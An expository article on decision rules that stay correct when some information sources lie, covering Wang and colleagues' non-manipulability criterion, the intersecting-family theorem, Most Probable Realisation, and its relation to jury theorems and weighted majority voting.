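# Decision rules that resist dishonest reports: when a rule cannot be manipulated

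## Reports from sources that may lie

People often have to decide a question of fact from the reports of others, some of whom may be lying. A decision rule is non-manipulable in a given situation if it gives the correct answer whatever the liars report. The idea comes from computer security and is related to two older theories: the theory of juries, which covers how well fallible but sincere people find the truth together, and social choice theory, which covers how to combine the votes of people who want different things.

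A user is deciding whether to install an app that is either malware or safe. She cannot inspect the code, but three strangers have reviewed the app, and each has called it either "malware" or "safe". If she concludes that it is safe, she will install it. However, some of the reviewers' accounts may belong to the app's developer, and she cannot tell which.

Muller, Wang and Sun introduced the criterion at a computer-security symposium, in *Provably Robust Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Sources of Information* (2020). They were unhappy with how people tested trust models, the programs that take in reports like these and suggest a decision. A model can look accurate against every attack its designers try and still fail against one they did not think of, so the three researchers wanted a proof that covers all possible attacks. Wang, Muller and Sun extended the work in *Provably Secure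 Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information* (2024), which adds attackers who collude and proves that finding the best rule against them is in general NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. Besides fake app reviews, they have in mind bogus reports of suspicious activity that get an innocent account blocked, and false routing messages that steer network traffic through a compromised device.

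### The model

A source is any person, account or device that sends the decision maker one report. A report picks one answer from a fixed list. A rule assigns an answer to every possible combination of reports. With three reviewers and two answers there are eight combinations, so a rule is a table with eight rows. Majority vote is one such rule, and always installing, regardless of the reports, is another. A different number of reviewers requires a different table.

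The honest set is the set of sources that are honest on a given occasion (Wang and colleagues call it a "realisation"). With three reviewers, there are eight possible honest sets, ranging from all three reviewers to none. The user does not know which of these is the honest set, but she may have some idea how likely each is. The honesty distribution Φ assigns each set H a probability Φ(H) that it is the honest set.

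Φ records how likely each source is to be honest and how the honesty of different sources is related. Suppose there are only two reviewers, and each has a 70% chance of being honest. If the accounts have unrelated owners, the chance that both are honest is 70% × 70%, or 49%. If one person owns both accounts, they are either both honest or both dishonest, so the chance that both are honest is 70%.

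| Honest set | Unrelated owners | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Only the first | 0.21 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.21 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The individual scores are the same in both columns, and yet the user in the second column effectively has one reviewer.

Everyone outside the honest set is an attacker who knows the rule. Attackers may lie, tell the truth or coordinate their reports, and the model does not restrict their motives or habits. It also does not depend on keeping the rule secret. Security engineers treat secrecy as a poor defence, and Wang and colleagues cite advice against it from the American standards institute NIST. Earlier defences often assumed much more about attackers. Wang and colleagues cite one, for data collected from volunteers' phones, that covers only attackers who lie at a fixed rate, alternate between good and bad reports,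 or collude by all sending the same false report.

Given the correct answer and the honest set, the attack space is the set of all report combinations that could arrive. Suppose the app is malware. If the first two reviewers are honest, only the third report can vary, so the attack space has two members. If only the first is honest, it has four, and if nobody is honest, it has all eight.

### Why the reports have no probabilities

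If an attacker knows the rule, we can't reliably estimate how likely a report would be if the app were malware, or how likely if it were safe. The natural way to handle unreliable reports is to compare these two likelihoods, so it fails against such an attacker.

Suppose the app is malware, the first reviewer is honest, and the other two accounts belong to the attacker. The first report is "malware" and the second is "safe". Under majority vote the third account settles the matter, so the attacker has it report "safe", and the user installs malware. Now suppose she has grown suspicious of the third account and adopts a reversing rule: where the first two reviewers agree she follows them, and where they disagree she does the opposite of what the third advises. The attacker has the third account report "malware". She installs the malware again. (Wang and colleagues make this argument with three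 possible answers, but two are enough.)

So how likely is it that the third account calls this piece of malware "malware"? Under majority vote the probability is 0, under the reversing rule it is 1, and before she has picked a rule there is no figure to give. The algebra puts the difficulty in one place. If c is the correct answer, the probability of receiving the combination of reports f is

$$P(f \mid c) = \sum_{H} \Phi(H)\,\beta_{H,c}(f)$$

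where β is the probability that the attackers, when H is the honest set, bring about exactly f. The attackers choose β, and they choose it after seeing the rule. Φ they do not choose, at least not in this model. Wang and colleagues therefore leave β completely free and reason from Φ alone, asking under which honest sets a rule is right across the whole attack space.

They call the probability of a given set of reports "undefined", which is perhaps a little strong. A Bayesian could put a prior over attackers' strategies and compute a number for every f. But the resulting rule would be good only against attackers who behave roughly as she expected, and an attacker who knows her prior can do something she thought unlikely.

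The probability of honesty, Φ, is easier to defend, though not beyond question. Who controls an account is already settled when the review comes in, whatever the user then does with the review. Wang and colleagues also assume that Φ does not depend on the correct answer, which seems harder to justify, because someone who has written malware has more reason to buy reviewer accounts than someone who has written a harmless calculator. An attacker who bought accounts after reading the rule would make Φ depend on the rule as well, so the original problem would return at the level of who controls the accounts. Wang and colleagues leave open how to estimate Φ, but mention clustering of suspicious accounts and game theory as possible methods.

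### Lying and error

The classic result on pooling unreliable reports, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, concerns people who are sincerely trying to get the answer right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern statement of it. If each juror has the same probability, above one half, of voting correctly, and whether one juror is correct is independent of whether the others are, then the probability that the majority is correct rises with the (odd) number of jurors and approaches 1. For example, if each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time in a jury of three and about 92% of the time in a jury of eleven.

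Condorcet's juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the probability stays the same whatever voting rule the court adopts. A fixed probability makes even bad jurors useful. On a yes-or-no question, a court that knows a juror is right 30% of the time can do the opposite of what the juror says and be right 70% of the time. Doing the opposite of what a liar says is the reversing rule, which failed above. Weighted majority voting, which gives better sources more votes, has the same problem. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, describe its weights as coming from the probability that each source provides accurate information, but a strategic attacker has no such fixed probability.

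A true report does not show that its author is honest, either. Suppose the app is malware, the first two reviewers call it malware and the third calls it safe. In the jury model, all that matters is that two reviewers were right and one was wrong. If some reviewers may be attackers, the honest ones could be the first two, either one of them alone, or nobody, because a malicious reviewer may tell the truth for a while to appear honest.

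The difference also changes what an accuracy figure means. If the three reviewers decide by majority vote and each independently has a 70% chance of being honest, the probability that at least two are honest is again 0.784. This was the jurors' exact chance of a correct verdict, but for the reviewers it is only a minimum. The user does at least this well against the worst attack, and better when an attacker happens to tell the truth.

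Condorcet knew about bad faith, and Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* lists its influence on collective judgments among the questions in Part IV of the *Essai*. English readers could easily miss this, since Keith Baker's translation of the introductory discourse omits the 28-page summary of that part. Condorcet refers repeatedly to the harm that manipulated votes do, but on Urken's reading he does not investigate how manipulation arises from the decisions of individual voters. His analysis therefore leaves out the attacker who studies the rule and chooses his vote to suit it.

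### Two assumptions about honest sources

So far, an honest reviewer has meant one who gives the correct answer. Wang and colleagues call this the strong assumption of honesty, which requires honest sources' reports to correspond exactly to the correct decision. Their weak assumption is only that an honest source's report does not depend on the rule in use or on what the attackers do. Condorcet's jurors make mistakes, which violates the strong assumption, but they satisfy the weak one because the choice of rule does not affect their error rate.

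The strong assumption is convenient because it means that if two reviewers disagree, at least one of them is dishonest, so the user can work out from the reports which sets of reviewers could be the honest ones. But it is plainly false in many situations. Wang and colleagues defend it for questions like whether an app is malware, where honest sources share the same evidence and there is one fact to find. They do not claim it for buyers rating a seller or for experts of different backgrounds recommending investments, who can disagree in good faith. They also concede that honest users have biases and that sensors malfunction.

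Their stopgap for honest mistakes is to count them as extra malice. If a reviewer is honest with probability 0.9 and, when honest, is wrong one time in twenty, the calculation treats her as honest with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The guarantee stays valid because a mistaken reviewer can do no more damage than a malicious one in the same position. But it is pessimistic, because it treats a random mistake as if a malicious reviewer had chosen when to make it.

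Mistakes that honest people share are harder to handle. Suppose all three reviewers rely on the same virus scanner, which misses one piece of malware in twenty. If each reviewer has a 0.855 chance of giving a correct honest report on an app that is malware, treating the reports as independent gives a chance of about 0.943 that at least two are correct and honest. The true chance is about 0.923, because the scanner fails for all three reviewers at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise gives shared evidence as one of the main reasons to doubt that jurors' errors are independent. Counting error as malice therefore works only if Φ includes the correlation between the errors.

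### Three meanings of "monotone"

The word "monotone" attaches to three different objects in this subject, and the three properties are easy to confuse.

A *distribution* Φ is monotone if adding sources to an honest set never makes it less probable, so Φ(H) ≤ Φ(H′) whenever H is contained in H′. In the table, the column for unrelated owners is monotone, with probability 0.09 for neither reviewer, 0.21 for either one alone and 0.49 for both. The column for one owner is not, because "neither" has probability 0.30 and "only the first" has probability 0. Whether the distribution is monotone depends on the sources, so the user cannot change it by choosing a different rule.

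A rule is *monotone* if more support never hurts an answer. Majority vote is monotone, but the reversing rule isn't. If the reports are "malware", "safe", "safe", the reversing rule gives "malware", but if the third reviewer changes to "malware", it gives "safe". Wang and colleagues prove a property of this kind for their own rule, Most Probable Realisation, which finds the most likely non-empty honest set that could have produced the reports and adopts that set's answer. If the reports divide between two answers and the rule gives "malware", it still gives "malware" after any of the opposing reports change to "malware" or to a third answer.

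A *family of sets* is monotone if, whenever it contains a set, it also contains every larger set that includes that set. The honest sets under which a rule is non-manipulable always form a monotone family, because each additional honest source leaves the attackers fewer combinations to try. This is true even if the rule itself is not monotone, as with the reversing rule. That rule is non-manipulable only when the first two reviewers are honest or all three are, and these two honest sets form a monotone family.

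Strategy-proofness, the usual standard in voting theory, is a different requirement. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting.

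## What a rule can guarantee with three sources and three answers

A rule can be non-manipulable under some honest sets and manipulable under others, so we need to find out which honest sets it covers. Wang and colleagues use an example with three sources, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and three answers, A, B and C. The string AAB means that sources 1 and 2 report A and source 3 reports B. There are 27 such strings, and a rule assigns one of the three answers to each, so there are 3²⁷ possible rules, or about 7.6 trillion. We don't need to compare them one by one, because whether a rule can cover several honest sets at once depends only on whether those sets have sources in common.

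### Attack spaces

Suppose that A is the correct answer. Honest sources then report A, and the others report whatever they like.

| Honest set | Reports that could arrive | Number of strings |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | AAA | 1 |
| {1, 2} | AAA, AAB, AAC | 3 |
| {1, 3} | AAA, ABA, ACA | 3 |
| {2, 3} | AAA, BAA, CAA | 3 |
| {1} | every string with A first | 9 |
| {2} | every string with A second | 9 |
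| {3} | every string with A third | 9 |
| nobody | every string | 27 |

Written out, the attack space for {1} is AAA, AAB, AAC, ABA, ABB, ABC, ACA, ACB and ACC. In symbols, if c is the correct answer and H is the honest set, the attack space is

$$a(c,H)=\{f : f_s=c \text{ for every source } s \text{ in } H\}$$

where f is a string of reports and f_s is the report of source s. A rule D is non-manipulable under H if

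$$D(f)=c \quad\text{for every answer } c \text{ and every } f \in a(c,H).$$

For short, such a rule *protects* H.

The definition has to cover every possible correct answer. Otherwise, the rule that always answers A would pass whenever A was correct. With this requirement, that rule protects no honest set, because it gets BBB wrong even when all three sources are honest.

It also follows that adding sources to the honest set never makes it harder to protect. If H is contained in H′, then any string in which all of H′ report c is also a string in which all of H report c. So a(c, H′) is contained in a(c, H), and a rule that is right on all of a(c, H) is right on all of a(c, H′). In the table, the three strings for {1, 2} are among the nine for {1}, so a rule that is right on all nine is also right on those three.

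### Two honest sets with no source in common

Suppose the decision maker receives AAB. Sources 1 and 2 may be honest, in which case the correct answer is A and source 3 is lying. Or source 3 may be honest, in which case the correct answer is B and the other two are lying. A rule must give the same answer in both cases. A is wrong in the second case, B is wrong in the first, and C is wrong in both, so no rule protects both {1, 2} and {3}. The same string shows that no rule protects both {1} and {3}.

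The argument works for any two honest sets H and K that have no source in common. Because no source is in both sets, every source in H can report one answer while every source in K reports another. The resulting string is in the attack space of H if H's answer is correct, and in the attack space of K if K's answer is correct, so any rule applied to the string fails to protect at least one of the two sets. The argument requires only two possible answers, and it holds regardless of how many sources there are or how likely each honest set is.

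No rule protects the empty honest set, where nobody is honest. Even if all three sources report B, the correct answer could be A, B or C.

### The intersecting-family theorem

So a rule can protect several honest sets together only if every two of them share a source. Mathematicians call such a collection of sets an intersecting family. ("Every two" includes a set paired with itself, which excludes the empty set.) The main theorem in Wang and colleagues is that this condition is also sufficient, so for every intersecting family there is a rule that protects every honest set in it.

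To prove the second half, start from any intersecting family and build a rule from it:

1. Given a string of reports, look for a set in the family whose members all report the same answer.
2. If there is one, adopt that answer.
3. If there is none, answer anything.

Step 1 can't find two sets that are unanimous for different answers, because any two sets in the family share a source, and that source sent only one report. The rule therefore protects every set in the family. If H is the honest set, all its members report the correct answer, so step 1 finds at least one unanimous set, and every unanimous set it finds gives the correct answer.

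For example, suppose the family is {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Any two of these sets share a source. The construction then gives majority vote, which adopts any answer that at least two sources report. Six of the 27 strings (ABC, ACB and so on) have no majority. Step 3 lets the decision maker choose any of the three answers for each, so 3⁶ = 729 rules protect these four honest sets. She might follow the source she trusts most in those six cases. That wouldn't improve her guarantee, because two attackers who know the rule will report the same wrong answer and avoid a three-way split, but it could help against attackers who fail to coordinate.

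The source that H and K share does not need to be honest. Pairwise overlap is enough because there is a single decision maker, who receives only one report from each source. Some closely related problems require more. *Multivalued Consensus* (Mizrahi and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies networks of computers that must agree on something although some of them are faulty. For certain tasks, every three possible sets of correct computers must have a member in common. The paper states this condition in terms of the faulty computers: no three sets that an adversary could corrupt may together cover the whole network. A faulty computer in such a network can send different values to different neighbours. Suppose two neighbours each accept a value because every computer outside some possibly corrupt set has sent it. To be sure that they have accepted the same value, they need a correct computer that both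 relied on, so the two sets they relied on must overlap with the set of correct computers as well as with each other.

The two-set condition also appears in work on unreliable communication lines. *Secure Message Transmission in the Presence of a Fully Generalised Adversary* (Dowden, 2015) considers a sender and a receiver connected by several parallel wires. An adversary can replace what travels along some of the wires and listen in on others. If the adversary cannot listen in, Dowden's theorem on one-way messages implies that the receiver can always recover the message if and only if no two of the sets of wires the adversary might disrupt together cover all the wires. Two disrupted sets cover all the wires exactly when the corresponding sets of intact wires have no wire in common. If we treat wires as sources and intact wires as honest sources, this is the intersecting condition stated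 in terms of the dishonest sources.

Dowden's impossibility result is a little stronger, because his sender may send something different along every wire, whereas the honest sources in the three-source example all report the answer. Even with that freedom, no code gets around the AAB problem. The adversary can disrupt one set of wires so that the second message looks like the first, or disrupt the other set so that the first looks like the second, and the receiver sees the same thing either way.

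If the decision maker knows only that at most t of her n sources are lying, the possible honest sets are those with at least n − t members. Every two of these sets overlap if and only if n is greater than 2t, which is the familiar threshold that the theorem gives in this case. She therefore needs at least three sources to withstand one liar and at least five to withstand two.

### At most half of the honest sets

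The complement of an honest set is the set of everyone outside it. An honest set and its complement never share a source, so no rule protects both. The eight honest sets in the example form four such pairs:

- {1, 2, 3} and the empty set
- {1, 2} and {3}
- {1, 3} and {2}
- {2, 3} and {1}

A rule can protect at most one set from each pair, so it can protect at most four of the eight. With n sources, there are 2ⁿ honest sets, and a rule can protect at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them. Frankl and Tokushige (2016), in *Invitation to Intersection Problems for Finite Sets*, trace this observation to Erdős, Ko and Rado, whose better-known theorem is about families of sets that all have the same size.

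This does not mean that a rule is right at most half the time. The half it protects may carry nearly all the probability.

A decision maker also never has to settle for less than half of the sets. Suppose an intersecting family is maximal, meaning that no further set can be added while keeping it intersecting, and suppose it contains neither H nor the complement of H. Since we cannot add H, some set K in the family has no source in common with H, so K lies entirely inside the complement of H. Every set in the family shares a source with K, and therefore with the complement of H, so we could add the complement, which contradicts the assumption that the family is maximal. A maximal family therefore contains exactly one set from every pair, and we can extend any smaller intersecting family to one that does.

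The reversing rule from the app example protects only {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, while majority vote protects both of these sets and two others. So the reversing rule never gives the user a better guarantee than majority vote, whatever she believes about the reviewers.

With three sources there are four maximal families. Each contains {1, 2, 3}, because no rule protects the empty set. If a family also contains a single source, say {1}, every other member must include source 1, so the family consists of {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. This is the rule "follow source 1", and there is one like it for each of the other sources. If a family contains no single source, it must take the larger set from each of the remaining pairs, which gives majority vote. Of the 7.6 trillion rules, 732 reach one of these families, namely the 729 versions of majority vote and the three rules that follow a single source.

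Listing the families soon becomes impractical as sources are added. With four sources there are twelve. Four follow one source, four take a majority of three sources and ignore the fourth, and four give one source two votes and the others one each. Brouwer, Mills and colleagues (2013), in *Counting families of mutually intersecting sets*, count 81 maximal families for five sources, 2,646 for six and more than 1.4 million for seven. For nine sources there are about 4.2 × 10²⁰.

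Pawelski and Szepietowski (2023), in *Counting self-dual monotone Boolean functions*, confirmed the exact figure for nine sources by a different calculation. When there are only two answers, each maximal family belongs to exactly one rule, and the functions in their title are these rules. Each rule is monotone and also self-dual, which means that reversing every report reverses the decision.

### Worst-case error

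Nothing so far has involved probability. The honesty distribution Φ comes in when the decision maker has to choose which half of the honest sets to protect. Wang and colleagues call a rule ε-robust if its probability of error is at most ε whatever the attackers do, and they give a formula for the smallest such ε:

$$\text{worst-case error}=\sum_{H \text{ not protected}}\Phi(H)$$

Guaranteed accuracy is 1 minus this, or the total probability of the protected honest sets.

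If the rule protects an honest set H, the attackers cannot cause an error when H occurs, so H contributes nothing to the sum. If the rule does not protect H, the worst that can happen is an error every time H occurs, which contributes Φ(H). The error therefore never exceeds the total. Attackers can reach this total if the rule protects one honest set from each pair. When such a rule does not protect H, it protects the complement of H, which is the set of all the attackers. They pick any wrong answer and all report it. The reports look the same as they would if the attackers were honest and their answer were correct, so the rule adopts it.

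When a rule treats the answers unequally, the formula can be too high for one of them. Suppose the app user installs only if all three reviewers say "safe", and each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of being honest. If the app is malware, one honest reviewer is enough to stop her, so her probability of error is at most 0.3³ = 0.027. If the app is safe, one dishonest reviewer can stop her from installing it, so her probability of error can be as high as 0.657. The only honest set that her rule protects is all three reviewers, so the formula gives 0.657, which is correct for safe apps but much too high for malware. Judged by worst-case error, majority vote is far better than her cautious rule, at 0.216. A user who minds malware much more than missing a good app could still reasonably prefer the cautious rule.

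Wang and colleagues state the formula as an equality for every rule, but I think the proof has a gap. A rule fails to protect H if attackers can force an error for *at least one* correct answer, whereas the proof assumes they can force one no matter which answer is correct.

 

Suppose nine sources are arranged in a three-by-three grid, there are two answers, A and B, and the honest set is exactly one row or one column, each with probability 1/6. Two rows never share a source, and neither do two columns, so a rule can protect at most one row and one column, which guarantees an accuracy of at most 1/3. A rule can do better by answering A if some entire row reports A, and B otherwise. If A is correct, this rule is right whenever a row is honest. If B is correct, it is right whenever a column is honest, because an honest column puts a B in every row. It is therefore right at least half the time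 whichever answer is correct, even though it protects none of the six possible honest sets.

The formula does hold for every rule if the worst case also includes the choice of the correct answer after the honest set is fixed. This stricter reading also relies less on the doubtful assumption that who is honest does not depend on the correct answer. A rule that protects H gives the correct answer whenever H is the honest set, whatever that answer is. The user's overall error rate therefore does not exceed the formula's value even if honesty and the correct answer are related, although her error rate on malware alone may be higher.

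### The best rule for three sources

A rule is optimal for a given Φ if no other rule has a smaller worst-case error. On the stricter reading, finding an optimal rule means finding the intersecting family with the greatest total probability. With three sources, this requires comparing four sums.

Suppose source 1 is an established reviewer and sources 2 and 3 are new accounts that may well have the same owner. The decision maker's beliefs might look like this:

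| Honest set | Probability | Complement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.30 | nobody | 0.10 |
| {1, 2} | 0.10 | {3} | 0.05 |
| {1, 3} | 0.10 | {2} | 0.05 |
| {2, 3} | 0.05 | {1} | 0.25 |

Majority vote protects the four sets on the left, so its guaranteed accuracy is 0.55. Following source 1 protects the first three sets on the left and {1}, which guarantees 0.75. Following source 2 or source 3 guarantees 0.50. Her best rule is therefore to follow source 1 and ignore the other two, with a worst-case error of 0.25.

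Majority vote and "follow source 1" differ in only one pair, since majority vote protects {2, 3} and following source 1 protects {1} instead. Majority vote is therefore optimal unless some source is more likely to be the only honest one than to be the only liar. In that case, the decision maker should follow the source for which the first probability exceeds the second by the most.

She can't always take the more probable set from each pair, because the sets she picks may not all overlap. Suppose the honest set is {1} with probability 0.40, {2} with probability 0.35 and {1, 2, 3} with probability 0.25. The probabilities of the more probable sets from the four pairs add up to 1, so a rule that could use all of these sets would never fail. But {1} and {2} have no source in common, so she has to give one of them up. The best rule follows source 1 and has a guaranteed accuracy of 0.65. This conflict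 can't arise when the distribution is monotone.

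## Independent sources with known chances of honesty

Suppose the decision maker knows each source's probability p of being honest, and the sources are honest independently of one another. The probability that a set contains exactly the honest sources is the product of p for each source in the set and 1 − p for each source outside it. If sources 1, 2 and 3 are honest with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the honest set is {1, 2} with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224.

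| More probable set | Probability | Complement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.336 | nobody | 0.024 |
| {1, 2} | 0.224 | {3} | 0.036 |
| {1, 3} | 0.144 | {2} | 0.056 |
| {1} | 0.096 | {2, 3} | 0.084 |

All four sets on the left contain source 1, so the rule "follow source 1" protects them all and guarantees an accuracy of 0.800. Majority vote protects {2, 3} instead of {1}, so it guarantees only 0.788. The decision maker therefore gets the best guarantee by ignoring sources 2 and 3, even though each is more likely to be honest than not.

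In this example, the more probable sets from the four pairs overlap, so she can keep them all. This is also true whenever the honesty distribution is monotone.

### A ceiling for every rule

A rule can protect at most one set from each complementary pair, so its guaranteed accuracy is at most

$$\sum_{\text{pairs } \{H,\,\bar H\}} \max\big(\Phi(H),\,\Phi(\bar H)\big)$$

where H̄ is the complement of H. In the table this sum is 0.800.

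That argument relies on the formula for worst-case error, which can fail if the correct answer is fixed before the honest set, but the ceiling holds either way. Suppose the correct answer is A or B, and the dishonest sources always report whichever is wrong. If source 1 reports A and the others report B, then either A is correct and {1} is the honest set, or B is correct and {2, 3} is. The decision maker sees the same reports in both cases and can be right in only one, so she does best to pick the answer whose honest set is more probable. The same is true for every other split of the reports. Her accuracy when A is correct and her accuracy when B is correct therefore average at most the ceiling, so the lower of the two can't exceed it. Tossing a coin can't raise her accuracy above the ceiling either, because it only averages the two probabilities.

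The ceiling is not always achievable. In the earlier example where {1} and {2} are the two most probable honest sets, the ceiling is 1, but the best rule guarantees only 0.65.

### Why a monotone distribution reaches the ceiling

Take the more probable set from every pair, and suppose that two of the chosen sets, H and K, have no source in common. Then H lies entirely inside the complement of K, and K lies entirely inside the complement of H. Under a monotone distribution a set is never more probable than a larger set that contains it, so Φ(H) ≤ Φ(K̄) and Φ(K) ≤ Φ(H̄). We also chose H and K because they were at least as probable as their complements. Together these facts give

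$$\Phi(H)\le\Phi(\bar K)\le\Phi(K)\le\Phi(\bar H)\le\Phi(H).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Two chosen sets can therefore be disjoint only if each has the same probability as its complement.

If there are no ties, the chosen sets always overlap, so one rule protects them all by the intersecting-family theorem. When ties occur, the decision maker can name one source in advance and choose the set containing it from each tied pair, so any two sets chosen this way share that source. Therefore, for every monotone distribution, some rule reaches the ceiling.

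Independent sources produce a monotone distribution if each is honest with probability at least one half. Adding source k to an honest set H replaces the factor 1 − p_k with p_k, so

$$\Phi(H\cup\{k\})=\Phi(H)\times\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

The fraction is the odds that source k is honest, and it is at least 1 exactly when p_k is at least one half. In the table, adding source 3 multiplies a probability by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which takes {1, 2} from 0.224 to 0.336 and {1} from 0.096 to 0.144. We can build any larger set by adding sources one at a time, and no step makes it less probable. (If a source is certain to be honest, the fraction has no value, but every set without that source has probability zero, so the conclusion still holds.)

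### Most Probable Realisation

The proof shows that an optimal rule exists, and Most Probable Realisation (MPR) is a simple way to compute one. Given the reports f, it adopts the answer of the most probable non-empty honest set that could have produced them:

$$\text{MPR}(f)=\arg\max_{c}\ \max_{H\neq\varnothing,\; f\in a(c,H)}\Phi(H).$$

Under a monotone distribution, the most probable honest set that supports an answer is the set of all sources who reported it. The decision maker can therefore group the sources by report, look up Φ for each group and choose the answer reported by the most probable group. With the probabilities in the table and the reports ABB, she compares 0.096 for {1} with 0.084 for {2, 3} and answers A.

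Only the most probable honest set behind each answer should count, because adding up the probabilities of all the possible sets credits the rule with cases that it gets right only if the attackers are careless. When the reports are ABB and B is correct, the honest set could be {2, 3}, {2} or {3}, and these have a total probability of 0.176, compared with 0.096 for {1}. But {2} explains the reports only if source 3 is dishonest and told the truth anyway. An attacker in control of sources 1 and 3 would have both of them report A, and then following source 1 and majority vote would both give the wrong answer. Answering B to ABB would let the rule guarantee a correct answer when the honest set is {2, 3} instead of when it is {1}, but there would still be no guarantee for {2} or {3}.

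Wang and colleagues prove that MPR is optimal for independent sources that are each honest with probability at least one half, and then for every monotone distribution. A short proof covers both cases. Suppose the honest set H is more probable than its complement. Everyone in H reports the correct answer, so the group reporting that answer contains H and is at least as probable as H. Only dishonest sources report a wrong answer, so any group reporting one lies inside the complement of H and is less probable than H. MPR therefore gives the correct answer however the dishonest sources divide their reports. This makes it correct for the more probable set in each complementary pair, which is enough to reach the ceiling.

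In the abstract of their earlier paper, Muller and colleagues call the scheme "most plausible realisations" and describe majority rule as a special case. If all sources are equally likely to be honest, and more likely honest than not, the largest group is also the most probable, so MPR adopts the most common answer.

### Breaking ties

The definition of MPR doesn't specify how to break a tie when the groups of sources supporting two answers are equally probable, and the choice can greatly affect the guarantee. Suppose there are two sources, each independently honest with probability 0.7, like the two reviewers with unrelated owners. Each is the only honest one with probability 0.21, so if they disagree, MPR has a tie.

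The decision maker might favour one of the answers and choose A whenever there is a tie. Then if B is correct, one dishonest source is enough to defeat her, because it can report A and create the tie. The rule protects only {1, 2}, and its guaranteed accuracy is 0.49. If she instead adopts source 1's answer in every tie, she also protects {1}, and her guarantee rises to 0.70. She could favour source 2 just as well, but she has to favour a source and not an answer. (A fair coin tossed after the reports arrive would also guarantee 0.70.)

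Wang and colleagues' theorem that MPR always protects one set from each pair holds only if MPR breaks ties by source, a condition their definition omits. A programmer can easily break ties by answer by mistake, for example by scoring the answers in a list and taking the first one with the highest score.

With more sources, she can name one in advance and adopt its answer whenever that answer is tied for first place. The proof of optimality then also covers ties. If H and its complement are equally probable and H contains the named source, the sources giving the correct answer rank at least as high as any other group and include the tie-breaking source, so she adopts the correct answer.

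### Weighted majority

For independent sources MPR is also a familiar voting rule. If we start from the empty set and add the members of a group G one at a time, we get

$$\Phi(G)=\Phi(\varnothing)\times\prod_{s\in G}\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}.$$

The first factor is the same for every group, so the most probable group is the one with the largest product of odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If each source has the weight

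$$w_s=\log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s},$$

the most probable group is the one with the largest total weight. MPR and weighted majority therefore give the same answer for every combination of reports, provided that each source is honest with probability above one half and the two rules break ties in the same way.

Wang and colleagues prove the same theorem, but in one step they assume that the winning group is more probable than all the other sources taken together. This can be false when the reports split three ways. If sources 1, 2 and 3 are honest with probabilities 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6 and report A, B and C, source 1 wins with a probability of only 0.090, while the set {2, 3} has probability 0.105. The theorem is still true, because the comparison of weights doesn't depend on that step.

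The base of the logarithm makes no difference to the rule. In base 10, sources with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have weights of about 0.602, 0.368 and 0.176. The second and third add up to 0.544, so they can never outvote the first. If source 1's probability of being honest falls to 0.7, the weights become 0.368, 0.368 and 0.176. Now any two sources outweigh the third, and the best rule is majority vote:

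| Protected set | Probability when p = (0.7, 0.7, 0.6) |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.294 |
| {1, 2} | 0.196 |
| {1, 3} | 0.126 |
| {2, 3} | 0.126 |
| Guaranteed accuracy of majority vote | 0.742 |

Following source 1 would guarantee only 0.700. The best rule changes when source 1's odds equal the product of the other two sources' odds, which is 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, or a probability of 7/9 (about 0.778).

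These weights come from the theory of juries. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), considered people who share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right action, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. If the two options are equally likely to be right beforehand and people judge independently, the most accurate rule weights each person by the logarithm of their odds of being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about testing one hypothesis against another, and that the same rule is called naive Bayes in machine learning.

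Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, illustrate the benefit of the weights with a group of five whose chances of being right are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two best members alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time, and weighted voting is right 92.7% of the time. Weighted voting here amounts to following the two best members if they agree, and otherwise taking a majority of the other three.

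A person's weight depends only on their own ability, but their influence also depends on who else is in the group. Someone with a probability of 0.6 always has a weight of 0.176. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, that person can help settle a disagreement between the two best members. In the group with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the same person has no influence.

The weights matter only in determining which groups outweigh the rest. Shapley and Grofman show that weights of 0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16 give the same rule for their five people as weights of 0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Simple majority is likewise optimal for many sets of probabilities. In an odd-sized group, it is optimal if the smallest possible majority, made up of the least trusted sources, weighs at least as much as everyone else together. A later note, *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority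 decisions in pairwise choice situations*, gives the conditions under which simple majority is optimal and those under which a majority among only the most able members is optimal.

### Why the guarantee equals the jurors' accuracy

Weights designed for fallible jurors also work against attackers because, on a question with two answers, a dishonest source has only one false answer to give.

Suppose that each source is honest with probability p, and every dishonest source reports the wrong answer. Each report is then correct with probability p, like the vote of a juror who is right with probability p. Under weighted majority with positive weights, no attack is worse than this one, because a dishonest source that told the truth would only add its weight to the correct answer. The decision maker can therefore guarantee the same accuracy against attackers as she would get from jurors with the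 same probabilities. Shapley and Grofman's 92.7% is thus also the guaranteed accuracy for five sources who are honest with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6.

As in Condorcet's theorem, accuracy also grows with the number of sources. If each source is independently honest with probability 0.6, majority vote guarantees an accuracy of about 0.75 with 11 sources and about 0.98 with 101.

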